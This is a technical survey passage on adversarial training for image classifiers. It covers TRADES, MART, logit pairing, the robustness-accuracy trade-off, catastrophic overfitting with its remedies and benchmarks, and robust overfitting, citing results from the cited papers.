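Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all distributions and classifiers. When they trained a network to tell MNIST 1s from 3s, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007, which they call very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the actual error.

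For more than two classes they use cross-entropy, and the penalty usually takes the form of a KL divergence:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

This is the TRADES loss, with $\beta=1/\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues describe the extension as a heuristic, and the KL version loses the guarantee. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.51 on the clean image and 0.49 on the perturbed one, the decision flips but the divergence is only 0.0008.

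TRADES searches for the $x'$ that maximises the divergence rather than the loss on the label. As in virtual adversarial training, the gradient of the divergence is zero at the original image, so PGD would never move from there. The program therefore first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The gradient is still tiny, but its size doesn't matter because a maximum-norm step uses only the signs of its components.

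In the earlier logistic regression example, with $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the correct class has a clean probability of 0.731. The perturbation $(-0.5,+0.5)$ lowers it to 0.378, with a divergence of 0.257. The opposite perturbation raises it to 0.924, with a divergence of 0.169. Both are local maxima of the divergence, and which one the search reaches depends on its random start. A search on the labelled loss would always find the first perturbation.

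**The weight update.** The program treats $x'$ as a constant, but the weights affect both predictions in the penalty. The update follows

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

with derivatives through $p_\theta(x)$ as well as $p_\theta(x')$. At the first perturbation in the example, the divergence has a derivative of $-0.354$ with respect to the perturbed score and $+0.295$ with respect to the clean score. The penalty therefore pushes the perturbed score up and the clean score down. Virtual adversarial training holds the clean prediction fixed and has only the first of these effects. In TRADES, the network can also become more consistent by becoming less confident on clean images, and the ordinary loss has to counteract that.

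### What β trades

With $\beta=0$ TRADES is ordinary training, while a very large $\beta$ favours a network that gives the same output for every input. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several values between these extremes and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a maximum-norm budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
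| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 added about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 added little more than one point for each point lost. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising $\beta$ across the same range increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

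On the wide architecture of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES with $\beta=6$ reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. Their original network scored 87.30% and 47.04% under the same kind of attack. With $\beta=1$, TRADES beat that network on both measures, with 88.64% and 49.14%, so its advantage did not come only from giving up clean accuracy for robust accuracy. But the training settings also differed, and this matters a great deal, as the comparisons below show.

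### More weight on misclassified examples

Some training images are misclassified even before any perturbation. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much these images matter. They adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 network, which got 13% of the clean training images wrong, and picked an equal number that it got right. They then retrained it while leaving one of the two sets unperturbed. Robustness fell sharply when they left out the perturbations on the misclassified images, and only slightly when they left them out on the others. A KL penalty also helped more when applied to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones.

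By contrast, the strength of the search mattered mainly for the correctly classified images. Using FGSM instead of ten-step PGD on those images reduced robustness, but using it on the misclassified ones made almost no difference.

Counting errors gives one reason for treating the two groups differently. If the clean answer is right, a perturbation that changes the answer also causes an error, so the adversarial loss already covers it. If the clean answer is wrong, the adversarial loss does not measure whether the answer is stable. Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), therefore scales the penalty by the probability that the network assigns to wrong classes on the clean image:

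$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'),y)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

An image with a probability of 0.95 on the correct class gets a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8. The search for $x'$ is ordinary PGD on the labelled cross-entropy. BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p,y)=-\log p_y-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k\Big)$$

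whose second term also penalises the strongest wrong class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5, the loss is $0.69+0.69$ when a single rival holds the other half, but $0.69+0.11$ when five rivals have 0.1 each.

Wang, Zou and colleagues found that removing the weight, the KL term or both made the network clearly less robust, as did replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy. MART's gain over TRADES therefore comes from several changes, and one of them, the boosted cross-entropy on $x'$, is not a consistency penalty.

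When the network misclassifies an example, a consistency penalty also encourages it to repeat the wrong answer on the perturbed version. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) calls alignment between misclassified examples unnecessary or even harmful, and proposes using inverse adversarial examples, which lower the loss instead of raising it. In MART, the labelled loss still pushes the perturbed prediction towards the correct class, which should limit the harm. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), which weights examples by a different measure, raises a separate concern about fairness, because weighted training does not treat all individuals equally.

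### Adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported a large advance on ImageNet. The method penalises the distance between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version. The evaluation used a targeted attack, which tries to make the network output one particular wrong class, and a maximum-norm budget of 16/255. Under this attack, the paper reported 27.9% accuracy for logit pairing and 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

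Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the 27.9% accuracy to 0.6%, with an attack that made the model predict the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of the images. The original evaluation had used 20 steps of PGD, and raising the number to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly. Their final attack was of the same kind and ran for up to 1,000 steps. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

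They tested the models the method's developers had released. The developers accepted the result but said the published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the two percentages may come from different models.

Plots of the loss around test images show that the penalty sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surface bumpier, which suggests that adversarial examples still existed but PGD needed more steps to find them. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the released version departed from the robust objective in two ways. It applied the labelled loss only to clean images, and its training search was targeted, so it did not look for the perturbation that most raised the loss.

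*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examined more variants, two of which need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different clean images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, networks trained with these two methods had 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy under standard PGD. PGD with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random starts per image reduced these figures to 4.1% and 5.0%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

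Pairing with adversarial examples did better, but inconsistently. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images per dataset at a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and these are the accuracies under their strongest attack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images and adversarial logit pairing | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Half adversarial images | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images and pairing | 10.5% | 13.5% |
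| Only adversarial images | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Only adversarial images and pairing | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The gain from 16.3% to 16.5% amounts to two images, and it came with a 4.2-point drop in clean accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues were not sure whether even the larger gains came from real robustness or from a distorted loss surface that their attacks could not fully overcome.

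TRADES also combines a clean loss with a penalty, but unlike logit pairing, it stayed nearly as accurate when the attack took more steps. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000, accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. One likely reason is that the TRADES search maximises the same divergence that the penalty then reduces. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines how TRADES can still mask gradients with some training settings.

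### Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

Shaham and colleagues saw clean accuracy rise slightly with adversarial training, whereas Mądry and colleagues saw it fall by eight points. Virtual adversarial training improved clean accuracy, but with TRADES at $\beta=6$ it was ten points lower than for an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable or a failing of current methods.

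Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy can be unavoidable. In a version of their example from the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and one strong feature equals the label 90% of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $10/\sqrt d$ times the label. With $d=10{,}000$, that mean is only 0.1 times the label, but the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the label.

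An attacker with a maximum-norm budget of 0.2 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.1 to $-0.1$. A classifier that uses the average is then almost always wrong, while one that uses only the strong feature still gets 90% right, because a change of 0.2 can't flip the sign of a value of $\pm1$.

This holds for every classifier. After the attack, an example with label $+1$ and a strong feature of $+1$ looks exactly like a clean example with label $-1$ and a misleading strong feature. Clean examples with a misleading strong feature are one ninth as common as those with a correct one, so a classifier with clean error $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $9\delta$. If it gets 99% of clean examples right, it gets at most 9% right under attack. Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust networks therefore learn different features from standard networks, and that these features also tend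 to match human perception better.

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. The inputs fill a line, and the label alternates between intervals of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that is perfect on clean inputs is always wrong under attack, since the other class is never more than $\varepsilon$ away. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without the attack.

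In both examples, the classes overlap or touch. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replies that the classes in standard image datasets do not. If every point of one class is at least $2r$ from every point of the other, the function

$$f(x)=\frac{\text{distance to class }{-}\;-\;\text{distance to class }{+}}{2r}$$

has the correct sign on all the data and keeps it under any perturbation shorter than $r$. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/r$, because each distance changes by no more than the perturbation's length. For such data, perfect clean accuracy and perfect robustness are compatible. The winding boundary in the section on exact equivalences cost clean accuracy only because its data filled the space right up to the boundary.

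But the function uses distances to the full classes, and a training set contains only a sample of each. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that training on a sample may not find a robust classifier, even when one exists and clean accuracy can be learned. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of distributions that each have a perfectly robust classifier, and for which an algorithm can learn perfect clean accuracy. Images seem to meet similar conditions, since human vision suggests that accurate and robust classifiers exist, and networks trained on images do well on new ones.

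The reply is convincing against the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy on these image datasets, but it doesn't show how to train a network that has both. Extra data, discussed in a later section, is one way to narrow the gap between them. Recent results also show that plain adversarial training does not reach the best possible balance. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 and measured 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Two existing additions, FPCM and RiFT, each raised clean accuracy by about half a point and AutoAttack accuracy by about two points, which still leaves a gap of about 39 points.

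### The losses under equal conditions

Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with a network that others had trained. Among the implementations that Pang and colleagues examined, the official TRADES code used the Gaussian start and plain adversarial training used the uniform one. The differences in settings between them also distort comparisons of the two losses. Pang and colleagues cite a finding that plain adversarial training, stopped early, matches almost all earlier improvements, including TRADES.

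Wang, Zou and colleagues compared the three losses on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and the same attacks at 8/255. The margin attack is PGD on the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy, and the robust accuracies of the wide network come from its best checkpoints:

| Network and loss | Clean | 20-step PGD | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, plain | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
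| Smaller, TRADES | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| Smaller, MART | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% |
| Wide, plain | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| Wide, TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| Wide, MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% |

On the wide network, the advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training shrank from 3.7 points under PGD to 1.3 under the margin attack, and MART's shrank from 5.9 to 3.9. The plain wide network's clean accuracy (87.30%) and FGSM accuracy are identical to the figures that Mądry and colleagues published, so they may come from the older network. If so, the smaller network gives a better estimate of how much clean accuracy TRADES and MART lose, which is about one and a half points.

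These figures come from the MART paper, which did not use AutoAttack. The paper checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, and SPSA did no better than PGD. This is weaker evidence against masking than it appears, because SPSA also left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST when its true accuracy under attack was at most 5.0%.

The 2026 study shows how much the choice of attack still matters. Gonçalves and colleagues' method rescales the network's internal activations and includes a consistency term, which rewards similar logits on clean and adversarial images. Adding the method to plain adversarial training, with the same network, data and schedule, raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7. CIFS, another addition in the same comparison, gained 2.2 points under PGD and lost 0.6 under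 AutoAttack. A three-point gain is also less than half the drop that Pang and colleagues found a slight change in weight decay could cause, so even results under a fair attack can't show which loss is better unless each is trained with well-chosen settings.

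## Why can one-step adversarial training suddenly fail, and can a regulariser prevent it?

FGSM requires the least computation of any inner step, but training on it can produce a network that resists FGSM but not stronger attacks. An early example is the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM, which had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Its accuracy on clean images was only 90.3%, so the FGSM perturbation made the images easier for it to classify.

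This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and most work on it follows a 2020 paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter. During one-step training, robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly disappears, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. Regularisers can prevent this on the usual image datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the best one-step methods now come within a point of multi-step training. But several regularisers still fail on other datasets or at other penalty strengths.

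### What the training curves show

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The collapse was not visible in the training log, because the network still classified FGSM images correctly.

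Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse too. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten steps defeated the network.

Images lose their robustness at different times during the collapse. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures started with a smaller lead for the correct class (a median of 1.02 logits, compared with 1.62). Images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network.

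### How the loss bends inside the budget

FGSM steps to the edge of the budget as if the loss kept rising at the same rate as at the clean image. Let $t$ measure the distance along the FGSM direction, from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the edge, and suppose that the loss of a two-class network is $0.1+4t(1-t)$. The slope at the clean image is 4, so FGSM steps to $t=1$, where the loss is 0.1 again and the network classifies the image correctly. Halfway along, the loss is 1.1 and the correct class has a probability of only 33%, so the network misclassifies the image. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches that point in two steps. FGSM training never includes that point, so no weight update corrects the error there.

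Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in a collapsed network by varying the FGSM step size. Accuracy was high at 6/255, close to the training budget, and dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network has learned to resist perturbations of one particular size.

Bending of the loss also gives an early warning of collapse. Teymourian and colleagues compute the cosine between the input gradients at the start and end of the step. The cosine is near 1 if the loss is almost linear and is $-1$ in the example above. Computing it takes almost no extra work, because the backward pass for the weight update only has to continue to the input. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Pan compared the training attack's direction with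 PGD's and found that their cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

The failure then sustains itself because once the one-step examples no longer have a high loss, training on them is practically the same as ordinary training. This also explains why clean accuracy rises.

### Free training and random starts

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It uses each minibatch $m$ times and divides the number of epochs by $m$, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. Its drawbacks are that each perturbation comes from a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and that the network sees the same images $m$ times in a row.

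Wong, Rice and Kolter kept the single step and started it from a random point. With noise $\eta$ drawn uniformly from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ for each input value, the perturbation is

$$\delta=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's signs, half the values end at the limit and the other half between 0 and $\varepsilon$. The perturbation therefore varies from one update to the next, and its Euclidean length is about 82% of FGSM's.

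A random start helps only up to a certain perturbation budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 with a random start and tested them with 50-step PGD. Accuracy was 57.24% at a budget of 6/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. On SVHN, a house-number dataset, accuracy collapsed between 4/255 and 6/255.

Noise-augmented FGSM (N-FGSM), which de Jorge and colleagues published in 2022, uses more noise and does not clip the result to the budget:

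$$x'=x+\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal U(-2\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon)$$

N-FGSM can move a single value by up to $3\varepsilon$, and its perturbation is about 53% longer than FGSM's, with negligible extra computation. In Mehouachi and Jabari's tests, it kept 49.51% accuracy at 8/255, where training with a random start had collapsed, and 25.11% at 16/255.

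### Penalties that keep the single step accurate

A penalty can directly discourage the loss from bending near each example. CURE and the local linearity regulariser use such a penalty mainly to reduce or avoid the search for a worst-case perturbation. The penalties in this section keep the one-step search and only need to make it accurate.

GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), compares the input gradients at the clean image and at a random point within the budget:

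$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

The penalty is zero if the two gradients point in the same direction. It contains input gradients, so training requires double backpropagation, and GradAlign therefore needs the most compute of these remedies.

ELLE, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024), tests linearity without any input gradients. It draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget, picks a point $x_c=(1-a)x_a+a x_b$ on the line between them, and adds

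$$\lambda\,\Big(L(x_c)-(1-a)\,L(x_a)-a\,L(x_b)\Big)^2$$

The three terms cancel when the loss is linear between the two points. In the earlier example, the loss is 0.1 at the two end points and 1.1 at $x_c$, halfway between them, so the squared term is 1.

The abnormal adversarial examples regulariser (AAER), by Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), penalises a symptom of the failure instead. An adversarial example is abnormal if the attack has lowered its loss, which happens when the step overshoots a peak in the loss. The penalty grows with the share of such examples in the minibatch and with how much the attack changes the network's output on them. It uses outputs that training already computes, so it adds little computation, but it has no effect until abnormal examples appear.

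### Concentrated gradients and a gentler step

Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to input gradients that are concentrated in a few values. They measure the spread of a gradient $g$ over $d$ input values with a participation ratio, a quantity borrowed from quantum mechanics:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2,\qquad \cos(\text{FGSM step},\,g)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

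The ratio is $d$ if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. For the gradient $(10,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1)$, it is 1.06. The FGSM step is 59° away from this gradient because FGSM moves the three unimportant values as far as the important one.

Their remedy replaces the maximum norm with an $l^p$ norm, which lies between the Euclidean norm ($p=2$) and the maximum norm ($p\to\infty$). The steepest step becomes

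$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

With $q=1.1$, the first value in the example still moves by almost $\varepsilon$, but the others move by only $0.63\,\varepsilon$. The program sets $q$ separately for each image to reduce the angle between step and gradient by a small fixed percentage. This adds about 2% to the computation needed for FGSM training.

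The participation ratio does fall sharply at the collapse, but the fall could as easily be a result of the collapse as its cause. The comparison that led to the theory is also weak. One-step training collapsed with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 and stayed stable with a Euclidean budget of 32/255. But on a CIFAR-10 image, the first budget allows a perturbation about 14 times as long as the second, so the difference may come from the length rather than the norm. Lowering $p$ at a fixed $\varepsilon$ also shortens the perturbation.

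The remedy works better than this evidence for the theory suggests. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 6/255, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 0.08% after FGSM training, 17.12% after N-FGSM and 19.79% after training with the adaptive step.

### Weight drift and the guard

Pan looked for the cause in the weights. Like many training programs, his kept a running average of them. Each update kept 99.95% of the old average and added 0.05% of the new weights, so the average mostly reflected about the last five epochs. While the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

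Pan then interpolated linearly between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the path, but robustness fell by 69–77%. He concludes that the weights drift in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, so training doesn't correct the drift, and that averaging cancels much of it.

His guard puts them back by force:

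1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images.
2. If it is more than 8 points below the best value so far, replace the weights with their running average.
3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and stop after five.

The threshold has to be fairly precise. In healthy runs, accuracy never dipped more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first dip at the start of a collapse was at least 9.6 points. On one seed (a fixed setting of the random numbers), a threshold of 8 led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.94%.

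The guard needs a training method whose average stays robust. Pan's combines ordinary cross-entropy on clean images with two consistency penalties:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+m\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

Here $z_c$ and $z_a$ are an image's clean and adversarial logits, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ hold these logits for all $B$ images in the minibatch. The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ here is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The squared term is the penalty from adversarial logit pairing. The nuclear-norm term comes from NuAT, an earlier one-step method.

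With the guard, four CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack and none collapsed. Without it, two of four collapsed to about 7.5%, and the other two averaged 50.67%. The guard reset the weights in only one of its four runs, so it rescued at most one. It could not have detected one of the two unguarded collapses, because PGD accuracy on the validation images stayed at 59% while robustness on the test images disappeared. The guarded run with the same seed survived without a reset, so chance must explain the difference. Pan notes that even adding measurements changes which seeds collapse, and that zero collapses in four runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

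The one real rescue is convincing, since resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, without a detector, also saved it (49.99%). But the guard can't save plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. Accuracy there ended at 38.34%, about what the averaged weights achieve without a guard. This also weakens the explanation. Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training, but his argument that averaging removes it assumes the drift has no preferred direction, and he says this assumption fails there.

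### The methods on one protocol

Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, using one architecture, one schedule and no extra data. Both newer methods followed the same protocol, so their results are comparable. The table gives averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, over three runs for most methods and four for the guard. The table also includes LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent the collapse and adds a consistency penalty.

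| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 1.47 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 3.48 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive lᵖ step | 82.18% | 46.77% ± 0.14 | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 77.67% | 47.38% ± 0.18 | 0.93 |
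| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 2.81 |
| lᵖ step, noisy start, consistency penalty | 78.23% | 49.62% ± 0.18 | 1.42 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 1.31 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 1.47 |
| Pan's penalties with the guard | 79.68% | 50.45% ± 0.20 | about 1.9 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 3.52 |

The guard's relative time is an estimate from Pan's 1.05 hours per run, and assumes hardware similar to the benchmark's.

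The protocol hides some collapses because it tests the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation images. FGSM training therefore scores 37%, even though the network has usually collapsed long before the last epoch. The large spread for ELLE suggests that the protocol can also select a collapsed network. The spread would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, in which case the network selected in the third run had collapsed but looked robust to ten-step PGD.

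Pan and Yao conclude that one-step methods can match or exceed PGD training with a fraction of the computation. The one-step methods exceed it by a wide margin only when PGD training doesn't use averaged weights. With averaging, PGD is slightly ahead of every one-step method on CIFAR-10, though it takes nearly twice as long as Pan's method and more than twice as long as LIET.

The $l^p$ step alone gains 9.5 points over FGSM with almost no extra computation, but the 49.62% result also depends on the noisy start and the consistency penalty. As a control, Mehouachi and Jabari trained the same recipe with an FGSM step. One of three runs collapsed, and the other two reached 49.34%. The $l^p$ step added almost nothing to robustness when training did not collapse. It raised clean accuracy by about three points and may have prevented a collapse, though three runs are too few to be sure.

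A regulariser can also cause a failure if its strength is wrong. NuAT does very well on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 14.41%, less than plain FGSM training. Pan's method also did badly on CIFAR-100, scoring 11.2% with its CIFAR-10 nuclear-norm weight. With a weight about a third as large, it reached 27.15%, slightly above PGD with averaged weights (26.90%), and the guard never triggered. The adaptive $l^p$ step with its CIFAR-10 setting also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100.

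### Which explanation fits best?

Another explanation treats the FGSM perturbation like a backdoor trigger, which makes a network give a chosen answer. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label that the network can learn to use. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* called this label leaking in 2016.

The best evidence for a trigger is that FGSM perturbations can raise accuracy. If FGSM merely missed the high-loss points, that would explain why it does no damage, but not why the perturbed images are easier to classify than the clean ones. Mądry and colleagues' network gained about five points. Teymourian and colleagues saw a much larger effect on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where a wide network trained with FGSM correctly classified 56% of clean images and 85% of FGSM images. LIET's good results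 are also consistent with a trigger, but LIET adds a consistency penalty, so they don't isolate the effect of the label.

The explanations are partly compatible. If a network has learned to recognise a trigger of one size, its loss will bend between the clean image and the trigger, and its weights must have moved for this to happen. The timing suggests that bending is the immediate cause, since two separate measurements detected it before robustness fell. Gradient concentration has only been shown to coincide with the collapse. Weight drift describes where the weights go, but the flat training loss nearly restates the problem, because once the one-step attack has stopped working, the training loss can't show that robustness has fallen.

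One could test the trigger explanation directly by computing the training perturbations from the network's own predictions instead of the true labels, and changing nothing else. If the collapse still occurred at the same point, label information could not be its main cause.

### Harder images and a second step

Teymourian and colleagues designed their method, SORA, to shorten the step when the loss bends. If the loss along the step is a parabola, the slopes at the two ends give the position of its peak. Let $v$ be the slope at the end divided by the slope at the start. For a step of length $\alpha$, the peak is at a distance $\alpha/(1-v)$ from the start, and the step should have stopped there. In the earlier example the slopes are 4 and $-4$, so $v=-1$ and the peak is halfway along the step.

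SORA uses a moving average of $v$ from previous minibatches, so it needs no extra passes. It fixes the numerator at 0.02 and limits the resulting step length to $2\varepsilon$. At the usual budget, the step is shorter than this limit only when $v$ falls below about 0.68. Each input value then moves by a random amount between zero and the step length.

On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its maximum almost throughout, but on PathMNIST it changed constantly. These are the AutoAttack accuracies on PathMNIST for three architectures:

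| Training | WideResNet-28 | SENet-18 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.33% | 0.42% | 8.02% |
| GradAlign | 1.69% | 0.68% | 11.34% |
| N-FGSM | 8.77% | 18.98% | 7.47% |
| AAER | 12.92% | 22.74% | 18.64% |
| ELLE | 18.64% | 39.88% | 18.64% |
| SORA | 31.73% | 34.76% | 25.74% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 38.68% | 43.50% | 43.09% |

GradAlign and N-FGSM, which were stable on CIFAR-10, mostly failed here. Three networks scored 18.64% both on clean images and under every attack, which suggests that each gave the same answer for every image. The transformer, ViT-Small, had not collapsed on CIFAR-10 even with plain FGSM, but this apparent resistance did not carry over to other data.

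SORA's success seems to depend mainly on its rule for the step length, although Teymourian and colleagues attribute it partly to the variety of its perturbations. In their test, removing the rule lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random sampling lowered it only to 45.35%. They kept SORA's settings fixed across datasets but did only limited tuning of the other methods, which may explain some of SORA's advantage.

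Two-step PGD beat every one-step method in the table. By the usual count, it takes one and a half times as much computation as FGSM training, about the same as ELLE or NuAT took in the benchmark. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, N-FGSM was slightly better than two-step PGD with a PreActResNet-18 (48.15% against 46.75%), so the second step is not always worth the extra computation. Still, a regulariser that increases training time by half should have to beat two-step PGD. Pan and Yao's published comparison does not include that method.

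## Why does robust accuracy fall late in training, and what prevents it?

A multi-step search prevents catastrophic overfitting, but a network trained this way still gradually loses robustness if training goes on too long. It keeps improving on adversarial versions of its training images while getting worse on adversarial versions of new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

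In a 200-epoch repeat of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, with the learning rate cut at epochs 100 and 150, accuracy under ten-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the robust training loss had kept falling. In ordinary training, by contrast, test performance usually continues to improve, or at least holds steady, long after the network fits the training set.

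Robust accuracy fell late in training on every dataset tested. Against maximum-norm attacks, it fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, further training of a published robust network reduced its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 37.3% to 14.5%, averaged over the last five epochs.

Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, because the decline starts after a sudden cut in the rate. Robust accuracy still fell, and its peak was lower than with the sudden cut. Wider networks had higher best and final robust accuracy, but the gap between the two remained.

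### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights that scored best. With a ResNet-18, these weights reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% reached there by the best checkpoint.

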